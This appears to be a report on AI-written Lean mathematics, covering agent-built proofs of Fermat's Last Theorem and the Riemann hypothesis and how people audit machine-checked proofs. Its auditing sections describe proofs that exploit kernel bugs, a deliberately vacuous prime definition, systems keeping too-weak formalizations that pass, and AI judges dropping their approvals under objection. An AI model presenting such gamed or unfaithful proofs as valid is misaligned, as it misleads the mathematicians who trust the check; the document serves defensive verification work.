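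Paris replied that the project also had 981 proved results, that the unproved statements were there for agents to work on later, and that the post was not a request to add the code to Mathlib. Commelin, one of Mathlib's maintainers, answered in a personal capacity that AI-written code looks polished whether or not it is useful, so projects outside Mathlib should use it extensively before anyone considers it for the main library.

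Mathlib's rules have become stricter but don't ban AI. According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, contributors must disclose which tools they used and how, and they must understand and vouch for all the code. The guide states that AI-written code was still below Mathlib's standard "by a large margin" in March 2026. Models have improved since, but in August Rothgang still considered the code not good enough. By then, the community had a label for AI-generated submissions, prohibited AI-written comments, and was discussing further changes.

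AI could also do some of the reviewing. *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026) presents a tool for the more mechanical parts, and *MathlibPR* is a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell when a proposed change is ready to merge. *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026) raises the possibility of letting AI tools write whole theories, and Tau Ceti is now building an AI-generated library on top of Mathlib.

### MathlibLemma: 1,506 new lemmas for $700

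Liu and colleagues used AI to look for the kind of gaps that slowed Tao's project. They gave GPT-5.1 the text of 109 Mathlib files and asked it to suggest useful lemmas that were missing.

| Stage | Statements left |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 suggested a lemma | 9,148 |
| The same model judged it mathematically correct | 6,150 |
| Lean accepted the statement as well formed, if necessary after repairs | 4,317 |
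| A standard tactic could not prove it immediately | 4,028 |
| At least one of seven models proved it | 1,506 |

The best single model proved 19% of the 4,028 statements, and all seven together proved 37%. Many of the others were also true, since experts proved 107 (78%) of the 138 they tried. Most of the remaining 31 lacked a necessary condition, such as that a set is not empty. The filter also discarded good candidates, since 46% of a small sample of statements that the model had judged false were correct.

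A lemma that passes Lean's check can still be rejected from Mathlib. Liu and colleagues selected six of the 1,506 lemmas, improved their names and proofs by hand, and submitted them. Mathlib accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and the researchers didn't pursue the other two. One of the accepted lemmas states that if two random quantities are equal with probability 1, they have the same variance and other central moments. The researchers chose not to submit all 1,506 because, at ten minutes per lemma, they would have taken reviewers about 250 hours.

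The proofs cost about $700 in model fees, or 46 cents each. At that price, a library with as many theorems as Mathlib would cost about $130,000, although these lemmas are easier than much of Mathlib. The number of theorems in a library therefore no longer indicates how much work went into it or how useful it is. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether a prover with access to their lemmas can prove more than one without.

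## What happened when AI agents built huge proof libraries?

In 2026, AI agents wrote two computer-checked proofs, each more than five times the size of Mathlib. Nobody reviewed their quality along the way, yet both are valid, and an AI rewrite later shortened one by more than 99%. But the agents wrote each one to prove a single theorem, and in at least one they proved many lemmas repeatedly. So the two proofs are better evidence about how to finish an enormous proof than about how to build a library that others can use.

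### How might an unreviewed library fail?

In February 2026, before either proof existed, Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked other Lean users to imagine AI tools adding whole theories to a copy of Mathlib and keeping the copy up to date by themselves. The tools' proofs might be ten times as long as an expert's and full of needless definitions, but they would prove the theorems. He asked how the library would collapse, if it collapsed at all, as long as somebody kept paying for the tools.

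Buzzard had a practical reason to ask. Imperial's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem needed many results that Mathlib lacked, and Buzzard guessed that Lean was missing up to about 1,000 of the definitions needed just to state the big new theorems in every field. People would need years to add them. Several of the replies made predictions that one can now test:

- Joseph Myers suspected that the bloat would multiply. If an AI writes ten times too much at every level, a proof with n levels could end up 10^n times too long.
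- Shreyas Srinivas expected a jumble of slightly different definitions of the same concept, as in the Archive of Formal Proofs.
- Anatole Dedecker doubted that an AI could prove much without Mathlib's careful design, and expected it to get into trouble when it had to rely on its own definitions.
- Floris van Doorn thought that most AI-written files would stop compiling every time Mathlib changed.
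- Bryan Wang worried that the library would outgrow an ordinary mathematician's computer.
- Alex Meiburg predicted that bad definitions would compound, because each AI would build on the nonsense that the last one had left.
- Alex Kontorovich was more hopeful. One group of agents could fill the library, and others could then shorten the proofs, generalize them and put them in the right place.

Myers's prediction is the most dramatic, and it depends on how the levels of a theory are connected. Suppose a theory has five levels and an expert would write 100 lines for each, or 500 in total. An AI that writes ten times as much would need 5,000 lines if its levels cite one another. But if each level also needs ten slightly different versions of everything on the level below, the top level still takes 1,000 lines and each lower level takes ten times as many as the one above it, reaching 10 million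 at the bottom. The total is about 11 million lines, or about 22,000 times the expert's version.

Terence Tao pointed out that something like Buzzard's library already existed. The Equational Theories Project had worked out which of more than 4,000 algebraic laws imply which others. It answered about 22 million such questions, mostly with machine-generated proofs that give people little insight. The project formalized only about 600,000 of the answers in Lean. The rest follow by chaining, since if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Each stored answer yielded about 37 in total, a high rate of reuse. But every item in that library has the same simple form, so the project hardly had to deal with competing definitions.

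Other objections were about the purpose of such a library. Patrick Massot raised one that no experiment can settle, arguing that people do pure mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it and building something together, so an AI-written library would be a loss even if it were better than what people could write.

### The merely-true proposal

Two of Mathlib's maintainers, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, had drawn up rules for a library of this kind in late 2025 but had not launched it. They called it merely-true because a theorem would only have to be true to be included. Under the rules, which thequantummilkman quotes in full, the library would automatically accept any contribution that passed Lean's checks without unproved gaps or extra axioms. Contributors would have to be identifiable, but nobody would review their work. Anyone could rewrite or delete existing material.

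The boldest rule was that whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, merely-true would save a copy of the old library, update, and delete every file that no longer compiled. Agents could then repair the deleted files and put them back. Van Doorn liked this rule because it would favor robust proofs and give developers of repair tools something to practise on. thequantummilkman feared that it would regularly wipe out large parts of the library, and preferred to keep the broken theorems and mark their proofs as missing.

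### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Imperial's project to formalize it has funding from 2024 to 2029, and its first phase assumes the deep theorems known by the late 1980s. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents running its model Claude formalized a complete proof over 11 days in August 2026, without taking any theorem for granted.

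The first attempts failed. The agents proved some results early on, but they soon lost track of what was finished and stopped working together effectively. Their work was still usable and makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated code.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's research group at Columbia University. It keeps a shared graph in which every node is a theorem statement, with links to the statements its proof relies on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows how the agents used it:

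1. An agent posts a statement that the proof needs. Before anyone works on it, other agents usually check that it is true as written.
2. An agent takes an open statement and searches the graph, which has a plain-language description of each entry, for results that would help. If something is missing, the agent posts it as a new statement.
3. The agent writes a proof that cites those other statements, whether or not anyone has proved them yet. Lean checks this proof against the statements alone.
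4. Once agents have proved everything below a statement, the platform marks the statement itself as proved. The last open statement in the whole graph fell at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed within seconds.

The graph recorded the state of the project outside any one agent's memory, which the first agents had lacked, so an agent that had forgotten the plan could look up what was still open. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files let an agent use a theorem before another agent had finished proving it. It also saved computing, because Lean didn't have to reprocess a long proof every time another file used its result.

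The run's record includes clear cases of agents reusing earlier work. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step in two hours and sixteen minutes that the others had expected to take weeks, mostly because one of its earlier proofs contained the hard part in a different form. That evening, an agent found that it could prove in a few lines a statement it had expected to take a lot of work, using two lemmas already in the graph and a construction from that afternoon.

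People occasionally set priorities ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority"), but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Claude produced about six billion tokens of output during the run, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted the proof.

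The method also works on a smaller scale. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, the result that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### What did the agents share, and what did they prove again?

The 29,511 theorems are only the part of the proof that agents could see in the graph. The proof files contain about 533,000 more lemmas, an average of 18 for each theorem, and each of these is local to its own file. So the share of all results that the agents kept to a single file is

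533,000 / (533,000 + 29,511) ≈ 95%.

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep its proof out of Mathlib, and duplication was one of its main answers. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files, or around 200,000, repeat a statement from another proof file word for word. About a fifth of the lines in these files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the proof, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. Browne and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their agents kept re-proving one fact about arrays, but they had deliberately emptied the library between problems. The Fermat agents had a shared library and still repeated themselves, because their helper lemmas never got into it.

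Adding every helper lemma to the graph would not have been a good solution either. The graph would have been 19 times as large, and agents would have had to search all of it for the few results they needed. It might be better to add a helper lemma only once a second or third file has needed it. A program could find these cases by looking for repeated statements.

Agents used the theorems in the graph far more than the helper lemmas. The final proof depends on 97% of the roughly 30,300 graph theorems they proved, whereas about 45% of the theorems in Mathlib aren't used elsewhere in the library. This doesn't make the Fermat collection the better library, because its agents posted a statement when a step toward Fermat's Last Theorem seemed to need it, so nearly everything they posted was bound to be used. Mathlib's contributors write for future projects. A fair comparison would count how many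 of the Fermat theorems get used in the next project.

The run also gives a rough value for k, the exponent that measures whether a growing library speeds up its own growth. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, 10,000 by the sixth and 30,300 by the end. They therefore proved about 2,000 a day in the first of these periods, when the graph held about 6,000 theorems on average, and about 4,000 a day in the second, when it held about 20,000. This gives

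k ≈ log(4,000 / 2,000) / log(20,000 / 6,000) ≈ 0.6.

The agents appear to have sped up considerably as the graph grew, though by less than exponential growth would require. Reuse is only one possible reason. As the graph branched, more statements were open at any one time, so more agents could work in parallel. The number of agents may have changed, and the agents may have split their work into smaller theorems later in the run. Separating these effects would require a controlled run with a fixed number of agents and a fixed set of statements.

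### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines, then 76,000

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, a Lean library of 17 million lines, also establishes a more general version of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

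One such library had more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained a comment, and hardly anyone could read it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese-language news report, describes how Lean users tried to shorten it. They first used automatic tools to delete all the code that the final theorems didn't depend on. This removed only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled.

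So unused material does not explain the proof's length. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, also supports this, since it shows that every file except the last is imported by at least one other file. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the mathematics that the argument needs, much of which no one had formalized in Lean before.

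Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewrite called *grh-lean*. Sernau had worked on it with colleagues and Claude, which wrote all of the new code. It comes in two editions.

| Version | Lines of code | Files | Times shorter than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 175,000 | – |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 800 | 58 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 800 | 229 |

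In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original. The more readable edition is four times as long as the compact one.

Sernau only outlined the method. The first step was to unroll the definitions, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. Sernau and Claude then looked for simplifications in the flat version and packed the result up again. A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose one file proves that f(x) ≤ 2x, a second file uses this to show that f(x)/2 ≤ x, and a third needs f(x) ≤ 2x and derives it from the second. Each file looks reasonable by itself, and all of them are used. The last two steps cancel out, but this is obvious only when the steps are next to each other. The algorithm by Hetzl and colleagues is similar in that it takes a proof without lemmas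 and finds lemmas that would shorten it.

Some of the reduction came from new mathematics. For example, Sernau and Claude found a different argument that avoids everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory. The factor of 229 therefore overstates how much the original could have been shortened without changing its mathematics.

Anthropic's resources may not have been essential. Another user, working on the same task with a single agent and a $100 ChatGPT subscription, reported having covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines by the time Sernau's version came out. At that rate the whole proof would have taken about 50,000 lines, although the remaining 30% could have been the hardest part.

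### Did the bloat multiply?

Taken as an exact formula, 10^n greatly overestimates the bloat. If the Fermat proof had seven levels, it would be ten million times too long, and an expert could write the whole proof in one or two lines. The Riemann proof was about 229 times longer than the compact edition. The formula gives that much bloat for two or three levels, but a proof that builds this much new mathematics must have many more.

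The likely reason, at least for the Fermat proof, is that its agents cited one another's theorems. When a proof can use a result without copying it, bloat adds up from level to level but doesn't multiply. Most of the duplication was among helper lemmas inside the proof files, where it couldn't spread to higher levels.

Myers was right that the bloat would be much worse than the factor of ten in Buzzard's thought experiment, and that it would arise at several levels. In the same discussion, Markus de Medeiros described an AI-written translation of Iris, a framework for verifying programs, from another proof assistant into Lean. The translation was about ten times as long as the original. Its early parts were not bad, but the later parts, which built on them, were full of enormous proofs. This is one project from early 2026, when models were weaker, but it suggests that poor early work makes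 later work longer, even if the effect is far smaller than 10^n.

Kontorovich's prediction about cleaning agents has held up well. Within five days, Claude had cleaned up a proof that Claude wrote, with people suggesting directions. But maintaining a library is harder than rewriting one proof in an important respect, because whoever cleans the library has to guess what later users will want. Sernau only had to preserve five theorems and could throw away anything else. Dropping the material on Vandiver's conjecture improved the proof, but in a library it could have broken the work of anyone who had been using it.

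### What happens at the next update?

Van Doorn's prediction about updates was too pessimistic for the Fermat proof, though the problem is real. When the proof moved from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of its 29,511 proof files had to change. Most of these, 19% of the total, needed individual repairs. The rest of the files needed no change, partly because nearly a third of the code, measured in bytes, consists of generated settings that switch off parts of Lean's automation so that changes elsewhere don't affect the proof.

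Under merely-true's deletion rule, if each update broke 26% of the remaining files and nobody repaired them, only about 40% would survive three updates. That might be acceptable for a collection of separate results, but not for the Fermat proof, because its final theorem depends on all 29,511 others and would lose its proof if any of them disappeared. A library whose results build on one another, as compounding requires, therefore needs someone to repair it after every update.

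Wang's concern about computers was justified at first. Building the Fermat proof from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. The original Riemann proof took 21 hours to build on a powerful cloud server. After Sernau's rewrite, an ordinary 12-core computer could build the proof in one or two hours if it already had a compiled copy of Mathlib.

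### Why a correct proof can be a poor addition to a library

During the February discussion, Buzzard reviewed a lemma that a contributor had produced with Aristotle, an AI prover. Roughly, the lemma is that a polynomial of lower degree can be larger than one of higher degree only within a limited range. For example, x + 100 is larger than x² only when x is between about −9.5 and 10.5. The proof was correct, but it was a single 30-line block specific to polynomials. Buzzard wanted the contributor to first prove a more general fact about any two functions where one eventually becomes negligible compared with the other. The polynomial lemma would follow from that, as would similar lemmas about exponentials and logarithms.

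The Fermat proof has the same weakness on a much larger scale. Its deep theorems, named after Mazur, Ribet, Langlands and Tunnell, are restricted versions that cover only what the proof needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Proving restricted versions was sensible if the aim was to reach Fermat's Last Theorem quickly, but anyone who needs the general theorems will have to prove them separately. Imperial's slower project is working toward a general version of one of the main steps.

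Smaller problems also get in the way of reuse. Anthropic published the Fermat proof without comments, because the agents' notes had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The Riemann proof initially came without a licence, so it was unclear whether others were allowed to build on it. Sernau's version has an open-source licence.

None of this matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, November 2026) treats verifying a one-off result and building a reusable library as separate tasks, with different advice for each. Most of the guide is about the first task, and it includes a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib.

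### Can agents build on their own definitions?

Dedecker's doubt has not held up. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents had to define modular curves, Hecke algebras and many other objects that Mathlib lacked, and prove thousands of theorems about them. After seeing the result, Buzzard concluded that such AI-written work is now "robust enough to be built upon".

So far, though, the evidence comes mainly from agents that built on their own project's definitions while working toward its goal. To test whether the Fermat proof is also useful as a library, researchers could have the same model prove a different theorem about modular curves twice, once with access to the Fermat files and once with only Mathlib. If the files saved a lot of work, they would add to what AI systems can prove. If the agents mostly rewrote the definitions to suit the new theorem, Srinivas's prediction of a jumble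 of incompatible versions would look more plausible.

Several projects are trying to make AI-written mathematics reusable from the start. One is Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib. Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, lists two more. Its page for *Lean Pool* describes the project as a compromise between Mathlib and merely-true that replaces human review with automatic style checks and a language model's judgement. By July 2026, Lean Pool had collected 129 projects with about 900,000 lines.

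Reservoir also lists AINTLIB, a number theory library that comes close to Kontorovich's idea of cleaning agents. One Claude agent writes a list of jobs, updates the library to the latest Mathlib every day and reviews attempts to make theorems more general. Other agents take jobs from the list and clean up proofs, generalize them or split them into lemmas. AINTLIB's agents therefore spend part of their time on work that the Fermat agents skipped. The library allows unfinished proofs if they are marked.

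Libraries like these will also be a better test of Meiburg's prediction that bad definitions compound. Meiburg's example was a definition called `greatestTwinPrime` whose formula has little to do with its name. Lean would accept it, and the next AI might prove theorems about it. Kontorovich passed on a counterargument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks mathematics corrects itself because an AI that defines a concept wrongly will fail to prove the theorems it expects to prove, and will have to go back and fix the definition.

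In the two huge proofs, the final theorem provided this kind of correction. Its statement uses only definitions that people have reviewed, so a bad definition further down couldn't change what the theorem meant, only make the proof harder to complete. That gave the agents a reason to fix the definition. A library without a final theorem doesn't give agents the same reason to fix its definitions. If nobody tries to derive an independently stated result from `greatestTwinPrime`, an AI could go on proving correct but useless theorems about it indefinitely.

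## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to audit?

A machine check saves people from reading a proof, but they still have to find out what it proves. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems that it relies on. Four things can still be wrong:

- The statement may not be faithful, meaning that it doesn't match the claim people have in mind.
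- The statement may look right but depend on an incorrect definition.
- The proof may rely on an extra axiom, or on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
- The kernel may have a bug that lets a false proof through.

The last two matter most if the author might be trying to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. So far this is a precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, reports having seen agents exploit bugs in Lean only when somebody asked them to.

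### How one definition can spoil a correct proof

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Suppose an AI system forgets about the divisor 1 when it writes this definition in Lean:

```
import Mathlib

def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = p

theorem primes_end_in_7 (p : ℕ) (h : IsPrime p) : p % 10 = 7 := by
  have h1 : 1 = p := h.2 1 (one_dvd p)
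  have h2 : 1 < p := h.1
  omega
```

The definition requires p to be greater than 1 and every divisor of p to equal p. Since 1 divides every number, p would also have to equal 1, so no number is "prime" in this sense. The theorem that every prime ends in 7 is therefore vacuous, meaning it is true only because there are no such primes. The same proof would show that every prime ends in 4. Each step is correct, so the kernel accepts the proof.

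A statement can also go wrong when a standard definition works differently from what a reader expects. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version in effect required that (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 up. Six kernels accepted the proof. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 was correct only for 6.

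Other mistakes prevent a proof. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it. In general, a mistake that makes a statement too strong blocks the proof, while one that makes it too weak makes the proof easier. If a system tries several formalizations and keeps those it can prove, it will tend to filter out statements that are too strong and keep those that are too weak.

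### Buzzard's four questions

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The post followed OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of 290 results, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that its main theorem had been checked.

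Answering the first question can take a lot of work when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully, and he thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that it had been proved.

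That evidence counts against only some errors in the definitions. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list. If a bad definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. If a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove.

A faithful statement also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, even if the AI replaced some of the steps. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down. It found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Anyone who wants to build on the written proof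 therefore still has to check it.

The second question is mostly practical, but compiling Lean code also runs programs that the author wrote, and these could delete files. Buzzard therefore put the Fermat code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The computer soon ran out of memory, and Buzzard could compile the code only after Anthropic gave temporary access to a much larger machine.

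### How Comparator answers the third question

The theorem a user sees on screen may not be the one the kernel checked. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits gives an extreme example. It found a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions and used it to make Lean 4.33.1 display check marks next to a nonsensical proof. The bug was not in the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

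Lean's *Comparator* is a tool that avoids relying on anything the author's file displays. The user writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof and imports only trusted code such as Mathlib. The author supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then takes these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports them as data, so the author's code cannot interfere with the later checks.
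2. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so this step also catches missing proofs.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through a second kernel called nanoda.

If the challenge used Mathlib's definition of a prime, Comparator would reject a solution that replaced it with the faulty one above. But it would accept the proof if the user had copied the faulty definition into the challenge. Comparator confines the problem of faithfulness to one short file that the user controls, but somebody still has to get that file right.

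Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves a definition for the proof's author to fill in. For example, a user who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might ask for a proof that it is equivalent to some statement X, expecting the author to define X as "true" or "false". The author could instead define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

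### Bugs in the kernel, and second opinions

nanoda is an independent kernel, a separate program that checks the same exported proofs. Chris Bailey wrote it in Rust, a different programming language from the one used for Lean's own kernel. A false proof normally has to get past a different bug in each program, which is much harder than getting past one.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple process on whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but both Lean and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains how in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A data type in Lean can have a parameter that it never uses. In certain nested types, Lean's kernel dropped such a parameter before checking it, so an author could hide an invalid expression there and use it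 to prove a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

nanoda did check the expression, but because of an unrelated bug, it failed to verify a type name inside it. Kumar's proof used an expression that exploited both mistakes. nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also fool Comparator.

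AI models helped people find several more bugs that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running the author's code in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. The table gives three others from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

| What went wrong in Lean's kernel | Did it also affect nanoda? |
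|---|---|
| It could treat two expressions as equal because both had matched a third, even if comparing them directly would have failed | No, nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| It could lose track of how many references to an object existed and corrupt its own memory | No |
| It could overlook an invalid expression when deciding whether something was a statement | Yes, nanoda accepted the false proof too |

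In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, questioned the value of a second kernel. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported several new bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with AI, and nanoda caught all of them. These cases are good evidence that a second kernel helps, although people were deliberately searching for the bugs. The last row of the table shows that two kernels can still both be wrong.

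Lean's developers have since added kernels that come with proofs of their reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's checking rules but not in the software that compiles and runs it. A translation into Rust, con-ron, reduces that remaining risk. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so people still have to trust the official kernel to some extent. But a bug there would undermine the result only if it had let through a mistake in this particular proof.

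Running several kernels may become impractical as libraries grow. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says that the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to that size, and that Lean needs a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

### How the communities checked the Riemann proof

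Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof eight days after Buzzard's post. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it by answering the four questions.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | The proof uses Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already reviewed |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
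| Does it prove that statement? | The community wrote a separate file with the statement, importing only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed the match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other independent checkers accepted it |

The one-line statement concerns the zeta function, which assigns a value to each complex number s other than 1. If that value is zero, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll's journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described this formalization more than a year earlier, so nobody had to read any of the 17 million new lines to find out what the theorem meant.

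This argument depends on the copy of Mathlib being genuine, since a changed definition could have changed the theorem. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports comparing all 8,322 Mathlib files with the official ones and finding them identical byte for byte. nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the exported proof and con-leche took just over three, both on powerful machines. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean at the time could not handle one of the proof's data types, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche.

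The more general results, about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, needed more reading because Mathlib had no ready-made statement for them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the release's own statements clause by clause. In two of them, a single strict inequality excludes known zeros whose real part is 0. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" would have made both statements false.

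A day was enough to establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not to explain why. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that no checker can supply that understanding, and that at the time not even Alpöge could explain the whole argument.

### How often are AI-written statements faithful?

Mathlib's experts had reviewed the Riemann statement, but AI systems also write many statements that nobody reviews. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only about 43% of the statements its system proved were faithful to the natural-language mathematics they were meant to express.

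The system used Lean to choose between possible answers to 378 mathematics problems. A small language model solved each problem 32 times. A second small model turned the four most common answers into Lean statements, and the system tried to prove them. It proved at least one statement for 28% of the problems. A program sorted the 314 proved statements into four types, and one person examined a sample.

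| Type of statement | Share of proved statements | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| True arithmetic | 40.1% | 6 of 6 faithful |
| Another true statement, for example about divisors | 33.4% | 0 of 6 faithful |
| Trivial, such as X = X | 22.9% | Not faithful |
| Flagged as false | 2.5% | The program had flagged correct statements by mistake |

The answer to one problem was 129. The system proved that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true but leaves out everything the problem asked about.

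The 43% is roughly the sum of the first and last rows, so it depends heavily on 12 audited statements. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as about 60%, and none out of six with a rate as high as about 40%, so the overall share could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%. The models were also tiny by late-2026 standards, and they were checking answers, not writing lemmas for a library. The figure is therefore a poor guide to AI-written Lean in general. The more useful finding is that an automatic check rated 73.6% of the statements as true and nontrivial, so such a check misses many unfaithful ones.

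Other audits found higher rates. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most human reviewers considered 47 of 59 statements faithful, about 80%. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), people confirmed 42 or 43 of every 50 statements that an AI judge had approved.

Stronger models still have trouble with faithfulness when the task is vaguer. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models read reports of real software problems and wrote specifications, which are formal descriptions of what a program should do. About half of the roughly 2,000 specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote failed an audit, and 95% of the failures involved faithfulness. In more than half of these, faithfulness was the only problem.

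The results also depend on how strict the standard is. *Fyan* (2026) took 150 statements that a benchmark had labelled consistent with their source and rechecked them under a rule that allowed only differences a reader could resolve at a glance. Of the 150, 56 no longer qualified.

### Can AI judges do the audit?

AI judges catch many unfaithful statements, but their accuracy falls on harder mathematics. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a judge classified 84.5% of statements correctly overall. It flagged 78 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, but only 40 of them were.

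The kernel can supply a second kind of evidence. If a system disproves a statement, or proves that its assumptions contradict one another, the statement is almost certainly wrong. The second test would catch `primes_end_in_7`. These tests flagged only eight of the graduate-level statements, but seven of those were wrong. They are more reliable than the judge but miss most of the errors, because a statement can be unfaithful without being false or vacuous.

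An AI judge's approval may also be easy to reverse. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes 17 statements that two AI judges both considered faithful. When the researchers pointed out that each problem should have one answer but its Lean version accepted two, both judges changed their minds about all 17. Whether they recognized a real mistake or just gave in to the objection, their original approvals were weak evidence that the statements were faithful.

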